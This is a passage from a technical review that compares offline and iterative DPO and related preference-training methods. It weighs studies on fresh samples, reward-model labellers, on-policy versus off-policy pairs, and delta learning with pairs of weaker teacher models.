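The single-stage run, which is the offline case, scored 2.3 points below the four-stage run. Using eight stages brought no further gain. Even the single-stage run beat ordinary GRPO with four stages (41.8%), so the choice of loss made more difference here than the number of refreshes. All these scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers tested each model every 200 updates and reported the version with the best average on the same five tests. That also makes gaps of one or two points hard to interpret.

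Other studies also found that the loss determines how much staleness a method can tolerate. When Liu and colleagues sampled 64 times as many responses once every 64 updates, ordinary GRPO did significantly worse on maths, but their modified loss removed the difference. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that a few old responses can dominate GRPO's updates. They corrected for this and report stable training at a lag of 128 updates. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports an off-policy method that equals or beats GRPO on maths and code. By contrast, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that a maximum lag of 8 updates worked best in its setup. These limits don't transfer directly to DPO, which doesn't use the probability ratios that cause much of the trouble in GRPO.

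### A few large rounds or constant refreshing

The evidence favours refreshing the pairs, but gives little reason to do so at every update. On maths, DPO did as well with a refresh every 100 updates as with constant refreshing. In the summarisation experiment, four rounds were nearly enough for the largest policy but not for the smallest. In the calculation based on coverage, most of the benefit also came from the second round.

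The case for three or four large rounds of DPO is weaker for chat assistants. In its successful semi-online chat runs, the Meta team refreshed the responses 150 to 300 times over 1,500 updates, so those runs don't test this schedule. Kim and colleagues and Dong and colleagues improved chat models in three rounds, but neither group compared those rounds with constant refreshing. None of these studies includes a direct test, which would require training one chat model in three rounds and another with constant refreshing, using the same reference model and number of labelled pairs for both.

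## Does the gain come from the fresh samples or from the model that labels them?

In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, most of iterative DPO's gain came from labels produced by a reward model trained on the same human comparisons that offline DPO uses. This kind of gain is the hardest to explain. The reward model can't add any information about preferences beyond what is in those comparisons, and neither can new responses that no person judges. Offline DPO learns from the comparisons directly, so it should do at least as well.

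If the gain comes from the reward model, a developer could use that model to relabel the existing pairs without generating new responses, but relabelling won't be enough if the gain comes from the fresh responses themselves.

### Why both routes should lead to the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and offline DPO arrive at the same policy under ideal conditions. RLHF fits a reward model to the preference pairs and then finds the best policy for it, while offline DPO fits the policy to the pairs directly. The conditions are that reward models and policies can express the same reward functions, training finds the exact optimum, and the network can represent the best policy. The result doesn't depend on how many pairs there are or how well they cover the possible responses.

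The proof relies on DPO's implicit reward being a reward model in another form. DPO and reward model training minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs, so they find the same reward function. The best policy for that function is the one DPO has already found.

For example, suppose people prefer response A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. The reward model and DPO both fit a reward gap of 1 in each pair. The policy then generates A and C, which nobody has compared. The reward model gives A an 88% chance of winning because the gap between them is 2. The DPO policy's implicit rewards also differ by 2, so it already predicts 88%, and training on labels drawn with that probability would not change it on average.

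In most setups, the labeller always picks the higher-scoring response. This overstates the reward model's confidence, which is the only reason the policy keeps changing.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for SPIN, a 2024 method that treats a human-written answer as chosen and the policy's own fresh answer as rejected. With a linear version of the loss, the gradient terms from the fresh answers average to zero because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one, so the method reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

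### A gap that the theorem doesn't predict

To see where the theorem fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained the reward model and the offline DPO policy from the same fine-tuned model, on the same set of about 93,000 human-labelled pairs. For online DPO, a policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Online training used the same settings and number of updates as offline training.

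Online DPO from the fine-tuned model beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points when GPT-4o judged the summaries. The lead stayed about the same when the researchers trained both methods on smaller fractions of the human-labelled pairs.

However, refreshing the samples can't explain that lead. What Swamy and colleagues call online DPO samples all its responses in one batch before training, so a run that starts from the fine-tuned model never gets new ones. That run differs from the offline run in two ways. The starting model wrote its summaries, whereas a varied set of models wrote the human-labelled summaries used offline, and the reward model selected and labelled its pairs.

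Another experiment suggests that the source of the text mattered a lot. Swamy and colleagues sampled two summaries per post from the fine-tuned model and had GPT-4o pick the better one. Offline DPO on these pairs did about as well as online DPO from the same starting model, so most of online DPO's lead disappeared once both methods trained on the model's own text. But GPT-4o also judged the results, so the offline run trained on the judge's own labels, while the online run's reward model could only approximate them.

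Refreshing the samples did contribute in a second set of runs, which sampled from the finished offline DPO policy and trained it further. This improved the policy on both sets of pairs and, on the human-labelled pairs, beat a second pass of offline DPO with the same number of updates. However, the refreshed runs used the offline DPO policy as the reference model, while the second offline pass kept the original fine-tuned model, so the refreshed policy was freer to change.

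Swamy and colleagues also examined other explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Weighing it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO controls distance from the reference model poorly | The gap remains when both methods use the same constraint | Weak evidence, because coverage theory predicts that the same constraint works less well on off-policy pairs |
| Extra samples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the online training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate | Counts against a general benefit from more samples |
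| Reward models make better use of varied data | Further training from the offline DPO policy still helped when all the pairs came from one model | Variety isn't necessary for a gain |
| Reward models generalise better | The separate reward model judged both held-out pairs and new samples better | Supported, but leaves open why it generalises better |

### Checking can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good reward model is simpler than a good policy, and therefore easier to learn from limited data. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy needs the right turn for every cell, and a small set of examples may not cover every cell.

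Language models face a similar difference. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to value each next token by what could follow it. Leaving out beta and the reference model, the value of adding token $a$ to the text so far, $s$, is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y} e^{r(y)},$$

where the sum runs over every complete response $y$ that begins with $s$ and then $a$. DPO has to learn these values directly from the pairs. RLHF and iterative DPO can first learn a simple $r$, then use sampling to work out what it implies for each token. On this account, fresh responses contribute computation instead of information. Offline DPO could do equally well if developers could restrict it to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to impose this except by training a reward model first.

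Their evidence that summaries are easy to check comes from varying the reward model's size. They had each reward model pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement.

If the explanation is right, online training should stop helping when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two settings by adding a step of online DPO after offline DPO. For two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, the extra step raised the win rate by only about 1 point. In the second setting, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Checking a summary then requires knowing the human-written one, and a model that knows it can copy it. Online DPO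 brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO did raise the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible causes. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement, and Swamy and colleagues didn't run a second offline pass to check. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model scored responses without access to the human-written summary, so its labels may have been poor, which would remove the benefit of online training under almost any theory.

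### The same pairs in a different order

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, had earlier attributed the gain to fresh samples. Their experiments at Google DeepMind used T5 models, an older family. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for true human preferences, both to relabel four public datasets (summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations) and to judge the finished policies.

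The policies and the labeller for online training each had 770 million parameters. The labeller was trained only on the relabelled pairs, so its labels drew on no new preference data. Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss for both online and offline runs, which differed in where the responses came from. The IPO loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two log-ratios in a pair, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

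Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so neither method could win just by moving further from it, which is a common problem in this literature. Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its best policy beat the best offline policy on all four datasets. The lead was largest on summaries and helpful dialogue. They tried several learning rates, constraint strengths and training lengths for offline training but only one setting for online training, so tuning can't explain the online lead.

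Tang and colleagues' most informative experiment kept the data the same and changed only the order. They saved every pair from an online run, with its label. Training on these pairs in the original order reproduces the online run almost exactly. They then shuffled the pairs and trained offline from the same starting model, at several learning rates and constraint strengths.

On most datasets, training on the shuffled pairs worked little better than training on the original offline pairs and clearly worse than online training. Chatbot Arena was the exception, with results close to those of the online run. Mild shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the evidence that DPO tolerates responses from slightly older policies.

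The shuffled run used the same responses as the online run, with the same labels from a separate model, so neither the labels nor the data's overall coverage was enough to produce the gain. The difference was that the responses in the shuffled run no longer matched the policy at each update.

Better responses didn't make up for being unlike the starting model's own output. Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from the final online policy and labelled them with the 11-billion-parameter model, whose preferences counted as correct in this experiment. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs that combined a response from the starting model with one from the online policy after 800 updates worked much better, about as well as the original pairs. The original pairs were also close to the starting model's output, because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned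 it on both responses in every pair.

The effect of data order depended on the loss. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on the better response in each pair instead of contrasting the two, the shuffled data matched online training. But Noukhovitch and colleagues found that old samples hurt fine-tuning on the better response more than they hurt DPO. One possible reason for the difference is that the shuffled data included responses worth imitating from later, better policies, whereas old samples come from earlier, worse ones.

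As policies grew to as many as 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of three tasks, while the gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed more slowly. Data order may therefore matter most for contrastive losses in small models, and these results may not carry over unchanged to current systems.

### Better judges aren't always better writers

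A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also be used to rank responses by their implicit reward. Tang and colleagues found little sign that policies that rank responses more accurately also generate better ones. This counts against the explanation that offline training fails because the policy ranks responses poorly.

The offline policies agreed with the true preferences on 60% to 70% of the original pairs by the end of training. The online policies agreed on fewer than half, yet wrote better responses. Even among the offline policies, accuracy on the pairs hardly predicted win rate.

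A policy can rank a pair correctly without becoming more likely to write the better response, because DPO and similar losses can lower the probability of both. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the probability of the chosen responses fell in every run, most steeply in offline training. Online training uses responses the policy currently writes, so changing their probabilities directly changes its output.

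The separate labeller was more accurate than any of the policies at choosing the preferred response. Its choices matched the labels on 70% to 90% of its training pairs. It remained more accurate than the policies on new responses from the online run, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. It also had an advantage over ordinary reward models because it processed both responses together.

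### What a reward model adds without fresh responses

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue that this better judgement is a major reason for iterative DPO's success. They distinguish explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score, from implicit ones, which derive the score from a policy's log-ratios. Iterative DPO normally uses an explicit reward model, while offline DPO has only the implicit one.

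The experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. A reward model built on Mistral 7B relabelled the pairs and judged the results, as a stand-in for true preferences. The explicit reward model started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model as the policy and learned from the same pairs, so it had no extra information about preferences.

Their offline method, DP3O, uses this reward model without generating any responses. The reward model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response in an original pair really is better. DP3O mixes that estimate with the original label to get a target $q$, then trains the policy to match it:

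$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}} = -q \log p_\theta - (1-q)\log(1-p_\theta), \qquad q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability of the original choice under the policy's implicit rewards. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 relies entirely on the reward model. If $\hat p$ is 70% and $\alpha$ is 0, the loss stops pushing the implicit rewards apart once they differ by 0.85, whereas ordinary DPO has no such stopping point.

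The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the chosen responses in the dataset. It also gives the gain in true reward over the starting model.

| Training | Average win rate | Reward gain | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.26% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 67.95% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.24% | 0.16 | not given |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.84% | 1.20 | not given |
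| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.69% | 1.71 | 2.67 |

The first round looks poor because it trained on only a third of the prompts, for about 25 updates. Over three rounds, iterative DPO made about as many updates as offline DPO, so longer training doesn't explain its lead.

DP3O closes about half of the gap in win rate between offline and iterative DPO, and about a third of the gap in reward, so Zhang and colleagues are generous in calling its performance comparable to that of iterative DPO. They report that it takes 42% less training time than iterative DPO.

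Still, closing half the gap is a lot for a method that generates no fresh samples. Two methods that softened every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO, at 54.67% and 58.30%, so softening the labels wasn't enough by itself. The benefit seems to come from the reward model's separate estimate for each pair. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the explicit reward model with an implicit one, performance fell.

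The result was less convincing with larger models. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, DP3O scored 17.6% against DPO's 15.1% with Mistral-7B, and 19.3% against 18.2% with Llama-3-8B. Both differences are small enough that a change of random seed could produce them.

### Separating the labeller from the sampling

An additional experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to separating the two explanations. They ran iterative DPO again, with an implicit reward model as the labeller. They also ran it with the explicit reward model's soft labels, the kind that DP3O uses. Together with the offline runs, this gives four combinations:

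| Responses | No explicit reward model | Soft labels from an explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 63.26% | 67.95% |
| Fresh pairs over three rounds | 66.76% | 74.25% |

Fresh responses and an explicit reward model both seem to help, and to help more in combination. Fresh responses added 3.5 points without an explicit reward model and 6.3 points with one. The explicit reward model added 4.7 points on the original pairs and 7.5 on fresh ones. With ordinary labels instead of soft ones, it added 5.9 points on fresh pairs.

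The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues give no error ranges for the win rates and ran the whole experiment on one small dataset. The original pairs also came from another model, so part of the gain from fresh responses may come from training on the policy's own text.

### When the labeller is wrong

Iterative DPO depends more on its labeller than offline training does. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing some labels before training the models.

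| Training | Average win rate, 30% reversed | Average win rate, 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.13% | 37.62% |
| DP3O | 59.60% | 39.89% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 40.85% | 19.34% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 44.15% | 12.80% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 54.40% | 11.33% |

With 30% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO but fell behind DP3O. With 45% reversed, iterative DPO got worse in every round, and the final policy won only 16.8% of comparisons with its starting model.

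These conditions are harsher than the percentages suggest. The simulated true preferences are themselves uncertain, and about 30% of the labels disagreed with the underlying ranking before Zhang and colleagues reversed any. Reversing 45% at random leaves only about 52% of labels in agreement with that ranking, barely above chance. The result therefore shows the risk of very poor labels but doesn't predict what would happen with typical human data.

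Even so, purely random labelling errors would probably not have driven the policy so far below its starting point. The reward model may have learned to favour some trait that the true preferences penalised. Iterative DPO then used the reward model's scores to pick the best and worst of eight responses, which would make the trait more common in the chosen responses. Offline DPO was harmed less because it never used the reward model to score new responses. Fresh sampling therefore makes the result depend more on the labeller's quality.

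### Why an explicit reward model might judge better

Several studies agree that explicit reward models judge responses better than implicit ones. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, an explicit reward model predicted held-out preferences best. A model that scored responses by their log-probabilities did worse, and measuring those log-probabilities against a reference model, as DPO does, lowered accuracy again. The same order emerged when the models had to pick the best of many new summaries. According to Swamy and colleagues, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) also found that DPO's implicit reward model generalises less well to unfamiliar responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse the difference in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

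Researchers disagree about the cause. Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, because DPO has to learn to write and to judge at the same time. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the output layer. In Pythia-1.4B, an explicit reward model uses about 2,000 parameters to turn the network's final state into a score, whereas an implicit one uses the layer that predicts tokens, which has about 103 million. They argue that this extra flexibility makes it easier to memorise accidental patterns in the labels.

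To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones. After three passes, the implicit model had memorised almost all of them and become worse at predicting real preferences, while the explicit model had memorised almost none. This shows that the implicit model fits noise faster under the same settings, but not that the explicit model can't fit it. The rest of its network has more than a billion trainable parameters, which could probably memorise the labels with longer training or a higher learning rate.

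Training settings may also account for some of the explicit model's advantage in the main experiment. Zhang and colleagues state that they used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, but their appendix lists ten times the policy's learning rate and twice its batch size for the explicit reward model. With only 4,700 prompts and a single pass over the data, the implicit model may not have trained long enough.

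### An experiment that would settle the question

Tang and colleagues found that the finished policy's accuracy at judging a fixed set of pairs doesn't predict how well it writes. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a better judge, but they changed the model that supplies the policy's training labels. The two findings are compatible because a policy can benefit from an accurate labeller without becoming an accurate judge itself.

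Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of labeller accuracy directly, with a language model judge defining the true preferences. Three labellers agreed with the judge 52.2%, 68.3% and 82.4% of the time, and DP3O policies trained on their soft labels won 70.4%, 74.8% and 77.1% of comparisons with the starting model. More accurate labellers gave better policies, but the win rate rose by less than 7 percentage points as accuracy rose by 30.

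The main evidence for fresh samples is the shuffling experiment, which kept the labels constant, and the main evidence for the labeller is the comparison between explicit and implicit labels, which kept the sampling procedure constant. Each gives good reason to think its factor matters, but neither rules out the other factor. The experiments used different losses, models and sources of text, so they don't support a general estimate of the two factors' relative importance.

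A direct test would begin with pairs sampled from the starting policy and labelled by people. Researchers would use them to train an explicit reward model and an offline DPO policy, whose implicit rewards would provide the alternative labels. They would then compare four runs:

| Responses | Explicit reward model labels them | Implicit reward model labels them |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled once from the starting policy | Run 1 | Run 2 |
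| Refreshed every round | Run 3 | Run 4 |

All four runs would need the same prompts and reference model, and the same number of responses, labels and updates. A judge that supplied none of the labels would compare the policies at equal KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues have run versions of the bottom row, but their offline runs used another model's responses, so they have not run the top row.

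If the gain comes from the labeller, runs 1 and 3 should do about equally well and beat the other two. If it comes from fresh samples, runs 3 and 4 should do best. Repeating the experiment on a task where checking a response is as hard as writing one would also test the theory of Swamy and colleagues, who predict that the explicit reward model would lose its advantage there.

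## When do pairs from other models work as well or better?

Other models' responses can contain good answers that the policy never writes itself. In the most complete comparison of the two sources, Sun and colleagues trained the same models on pairs from each.

### Two rounds in every order

The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, and PairRM ranked both sets. Sun and colleagues trained three models for two rounds, trying every order of the two sources. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

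| Round 1, round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.59% | 8.12% | 5.81% |
| Off-policy | 27.73% | 20.77% | 5.97% |
| On-policy | 34.04% | 13.70% | 4.21% |
| Off-policy, off-policy | 27.83% | 23.77% | 6.44% |
| Off-policy, on-policy | 40.57% | 33.28% | 4.92% |
| On-policy, off-policy | 36.36% | 22.22% | 5.73% |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.52% | 19.16% | 5.55% |

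Llama-3 gained more from on-policy pairs in every comparison, and a second round on UltraFeedback added only 0.1 points. Zephyr gained more from UltraFeedback in the first round, improving by 12.7 points compared with 5.6 from on-policy pairs. After the UltraFeedback round, however, on-policy pairs added 12.5 points, while more UltraFeedback pairs added 3.0. Zephyr therefore did best with UltraFeedback pairs followed by on-policy ones, finishing 14 points ahead of two on-policy rounds. Phi-2's scores were all too low for a useful comparison of the two sources.

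Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences, but the Zephyr checkpoint had received only supervised fine-tuning. That probably explains much of the difference, since Zephyr had more to learn from other models.

None of the six schedules is a matched offline run for the two on-policy rounds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing.

### Diverse pairs first, better pairs later

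Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy knows little about what the labeller likes and learns most from diverse pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already find good responses and learns most from high-quality pairs.

To separate these properties from the benefit of training on the policy's own text, they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate a third set of pairs for Zephyr. By their measurements, these responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. The next table shows how many points each set added.

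| Source of the pairs | Starting from fine-tuned Zephyr | After a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.65 | +3.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.41 | +8.55 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.58 | +12.51 |

The results fit the two stages, but the sets differ in more than diversity and quality. UltraFeedback's responses come from models of very different strength, so the chosen response may be much better than the rejected one. Two samples from the same Llama model are likely to be closer in quality. Zephyr may at first have needed a clear quality gap rather than diversity. A second round on UltraFeedback would probably have helped less under any theory. Zephyr's own pairs also beat Llama's by 4 points in the later round, so training Zephyr on its own text may have had a separate benefit.

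### A test to run before training

If the only evidence for a stage is which pairs worked better, the stage just restates the results. Sun and colleagues avoid this with a test that a developer can run before training. For each prompt, the labeller compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the off-policy set. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the developer should train on-policy, and otherwise off-policy.

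In theory, the test measures which source's probabilities better match the labeller's ranking of responses. Sun and colleagues assume that each source assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's. Under this assumption, the measure reduces to how often the labeller prefers each source's responses.

The policy's share of wins was 62% for the starting Llama-3 model, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper defines the score as the off-policy share, but its threshold and results make sense only if the score is the policy's share.) After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and on-policy pairs then worked better, as the score predicted.

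Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Across five models with three starting points each, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. This overstates its accuracy, because nine of the 15 cases come from Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, whose scores all stayed below 10% and differed by at most 2.5 points between the two sources. On the other two models, the test was right in five of six cases.

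The prediction failed after Zephyr had trained on its own responses. Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, but UltraFeedback then helped more by 3.1 points. A gap that small could be due to the random seed. Sun and colleagues instead attribute it to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons after correction for length. If length biased the labeller here, every score should be corrected for it, not only the one that failed.

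A worse failure occurred with the SLiC loss. Llama-3 had a 66% share of wins after a round on UltraFeedback, so the test favoured on-policy pairs. Training on them cut the model's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. The test compares the quality of two sources and can't detect unstable training.

So the test has some predictive value, but it amounts to training on whichever source the labeller prefers, which doesn't require the idea of stages. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same model can be in different stages relative to different off-policy sets, so a stage isn't a property of the model alone.

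### Where the good responses lie

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, had proposed a different condition. They studied small artificial problems as well as language models, and found that on-policy sampling helped most when the starting model was unlikely to produce the best responses. When it was already likely to produce them, offline fine-tuning on preferred responses could be enough.

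Tajwar and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on preferred responses shifts probability slowly because the objective is to make all of them more likely. In their account, sampling on-policy and lowering the probability of rejected responses both let the policy concentrate sooner on a subset of good responses. Offline DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses, but they found that on-policy sampling helped further.

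This seems to conflict with the Zephyr result, where the weaker model needed off-policy pairs first. But Tajwar and colleagues describe preference data as typically sampled from the starting model, so an offline set would begin with the same shortage of good responses as on-policy training. UltraFeedback gave Zephyr better responses from the start than its first on-policy round, which used only what the starting model could write.

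The two findings together suggest that on-policy sampling is most useful when the policy produces good responses only occasionally. If it almost never produces them, it needs either exploration or another model's text.

### Learning from two weaker models

Other models' responses can help even when they are no better than the policy's own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, even if both are weak.

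They first showed this with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response, and fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

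A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps explain the overshoot. Suppose that the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_r$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

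If the rejected responses come from the reference model and beta is 1, the result is $\pi_c$, so DPO only imitates the chosen responses. With the same rejected responses and a beta of 0.1, the exponent is 10, and the policy moves away from the reference model in the same direction but far past $\pi_c$. Under the formula, the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve only in special cases like the first, though Pan and colleagues take it to imply such a limit in general.

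Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to a full training recipe. They started from the fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B model and kept the original 271,000 prompts. They needed no judge because one small model wrote every chosen response and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response. The table gives the average over 11 tests and the AlpacaEval 2 score.

| Preference pairs | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
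|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Training on the best of these sets gave a slightly higher score than training on the original pairs, which used responses from much larger models and cost about $10,000 to label with GPT-4o. The original pairs also included some of the policy's own answers, which the Tülu 3 team had found useful, so a wholly off-policy set matched a partly on-policy one. The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B, which scored 55.0 with the new data and 54.8 with its original data. None of these experiments included iterative DPO.

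Geng and colleagues built 21 sets of preference pairs from seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered mainly when they were much worse than the policy's own.

Two sets of pairs made the policy worse. Both used chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, which may have taught an 8-billion-parameter policy to avoid good behaviour. Tang and colleagues' disappointing results with pairs from a strong policy also suggest that high quality alone isn't enough.

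Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. Measure each model's skill by the cosine similarity between its parameters and the correct ones, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the two teachers and $\alpha_0$ for the student. Subtracting the weaker teacher's (normalised) parameters from the stronger one's gives a direction with a useful signal of

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2).$$

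The rest of the direction comes from the teachers' mistakes. With many parameters, those mistakes rarely line up with the student's own, so the student improves if training stops early enough. The signal weakens as the student gets better. If the teachers' skills differ by 0.2, the signal is 0.15 for a student with skill 0.5 and 0.04 for one with skill 0.9. In this simple setting, a fixed pair of teachers helps a strong student less.

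### How good must the chosen response be?

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one. They also started from the Tülu 3 8B model, used a reward model to sort the responses to each prompt into five quality levels, and averaged three training runs for each result. With UltraFeedback prompts, AlpacaEval scores stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when they paired the best response with rejected ones of varying quality. Scores varied more, from 25.8% to 36.5%, when they kept the rejected response at the worst level and varied the chosen one.

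They also tested the quality of the chosen responses separately from the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap almost constant raised the score from 24.3% to 33.0%. Nearly doubling the gap while keeping the same chosen responses raised it only from 31.6% to 33.0%.

These results conflict less with delta learning than they first appear to. Geng and colleagues also found that very weak chosen responses held the policy back and that widening the gap eventually stopped helping. Pan and colleagues' lower levels probably included responses worse than the policy's own. The tests also differ in sensitivity. GSM8K accuracy moved by only a point or two in most of Pan and colleagues' comparisons, so their evidence comes largely from AlpacaEval.

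Their next experiment kept the best responses as the chosen ones and sampled new rejected responses from the current policy during training. In theory, this should be close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, as with SPIN, because a small beta gives every pair nearly the same weight.

| Training | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best responses | 35.8% | 18.7% |
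| DPO with fresh rejected responses | 37.6% | 19.0% |
| Offline DPO, best against worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |

Fresh rejected responses therefore gave no consistent advantage over offline DPO. Refreshing probably won't help much unless some of the chosen responses also come from the new samples.

A small share of on-policy text did help. Pan and colleagues sampled responses from the policy and mixed them into an off-policy set as rejected responses. With high-quality chosen responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% raised it to 39.2%. With low-quality chosen responses, the same shares raised it from 25.8% to only 27.7% and 27.4%. GSM8K accuracy also rose slightly, but TruthfulQA fell by about 2 points in the high-quality set. They didn't try larger shares, citing reports of unstable training, so the best proportion is unknown.

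### Olmo 3 and the risks of a fixed pair of teachers

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning to train its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers first tried to improve their older preference data by having stronger models write the responses. This brought no gain, probably because the chosen and rejected responses were now both too good to differ much.

The final recipe in *Olmo 3* restored the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it included 125,000 pairs with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Another 125,000 pairs came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and were built to keep that contrast large. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations. *Olmo 3* reports that the two main sets improved different skills and that combining them worked best.

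More recent work finds problems with using only two teachers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that if one model writes every chosen response, any habit of that model helps to predict the label. Suppose that the chosen model shows some feature with probability $p_c$ and the rejected model with probability $p_r$. A classifier that sees only this feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

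$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the chosen model uses bullet points in 60% of its responses and the other in 30%, you can pick the chosen response 65% of the time from bullet points alone. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this bias, and DPO could amplify it. By Pan and colleagues' formula, the exact solution at a beta of 0.1 would multiply the odds of using bullet points by 3.5 to the tenth power, or about 276,000. Real training stops far short of that, but every step in that direction lowers the loss.

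Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from an existing judged dataset and replaced its responses with those of two Qwen3 models. On average, the original data improved all six models they trained, but the Qwen3 data made half of them worse and helped the others little or not at all. They also trained OLMo2-1B, whose developers had designed the prompts for it. It gained 4.8 points from the original data and lost an average of 0.1 when trained on responses from various pairs of teacher models. The original data had a judge as well as more varied teachers, so variety doesn't account for the whole difference.

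To test variety without a judge, they drew responses from nine models and used benchmark scores to decide which should be chosen. Training on these responses beat training on data from the average pair of teachers for three of four models, but did much worse than training on judged data. This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who matched judged data on two models with just two teachers. The studies used different teachers, prompts and policies, and neither study fully explains the disagreement.

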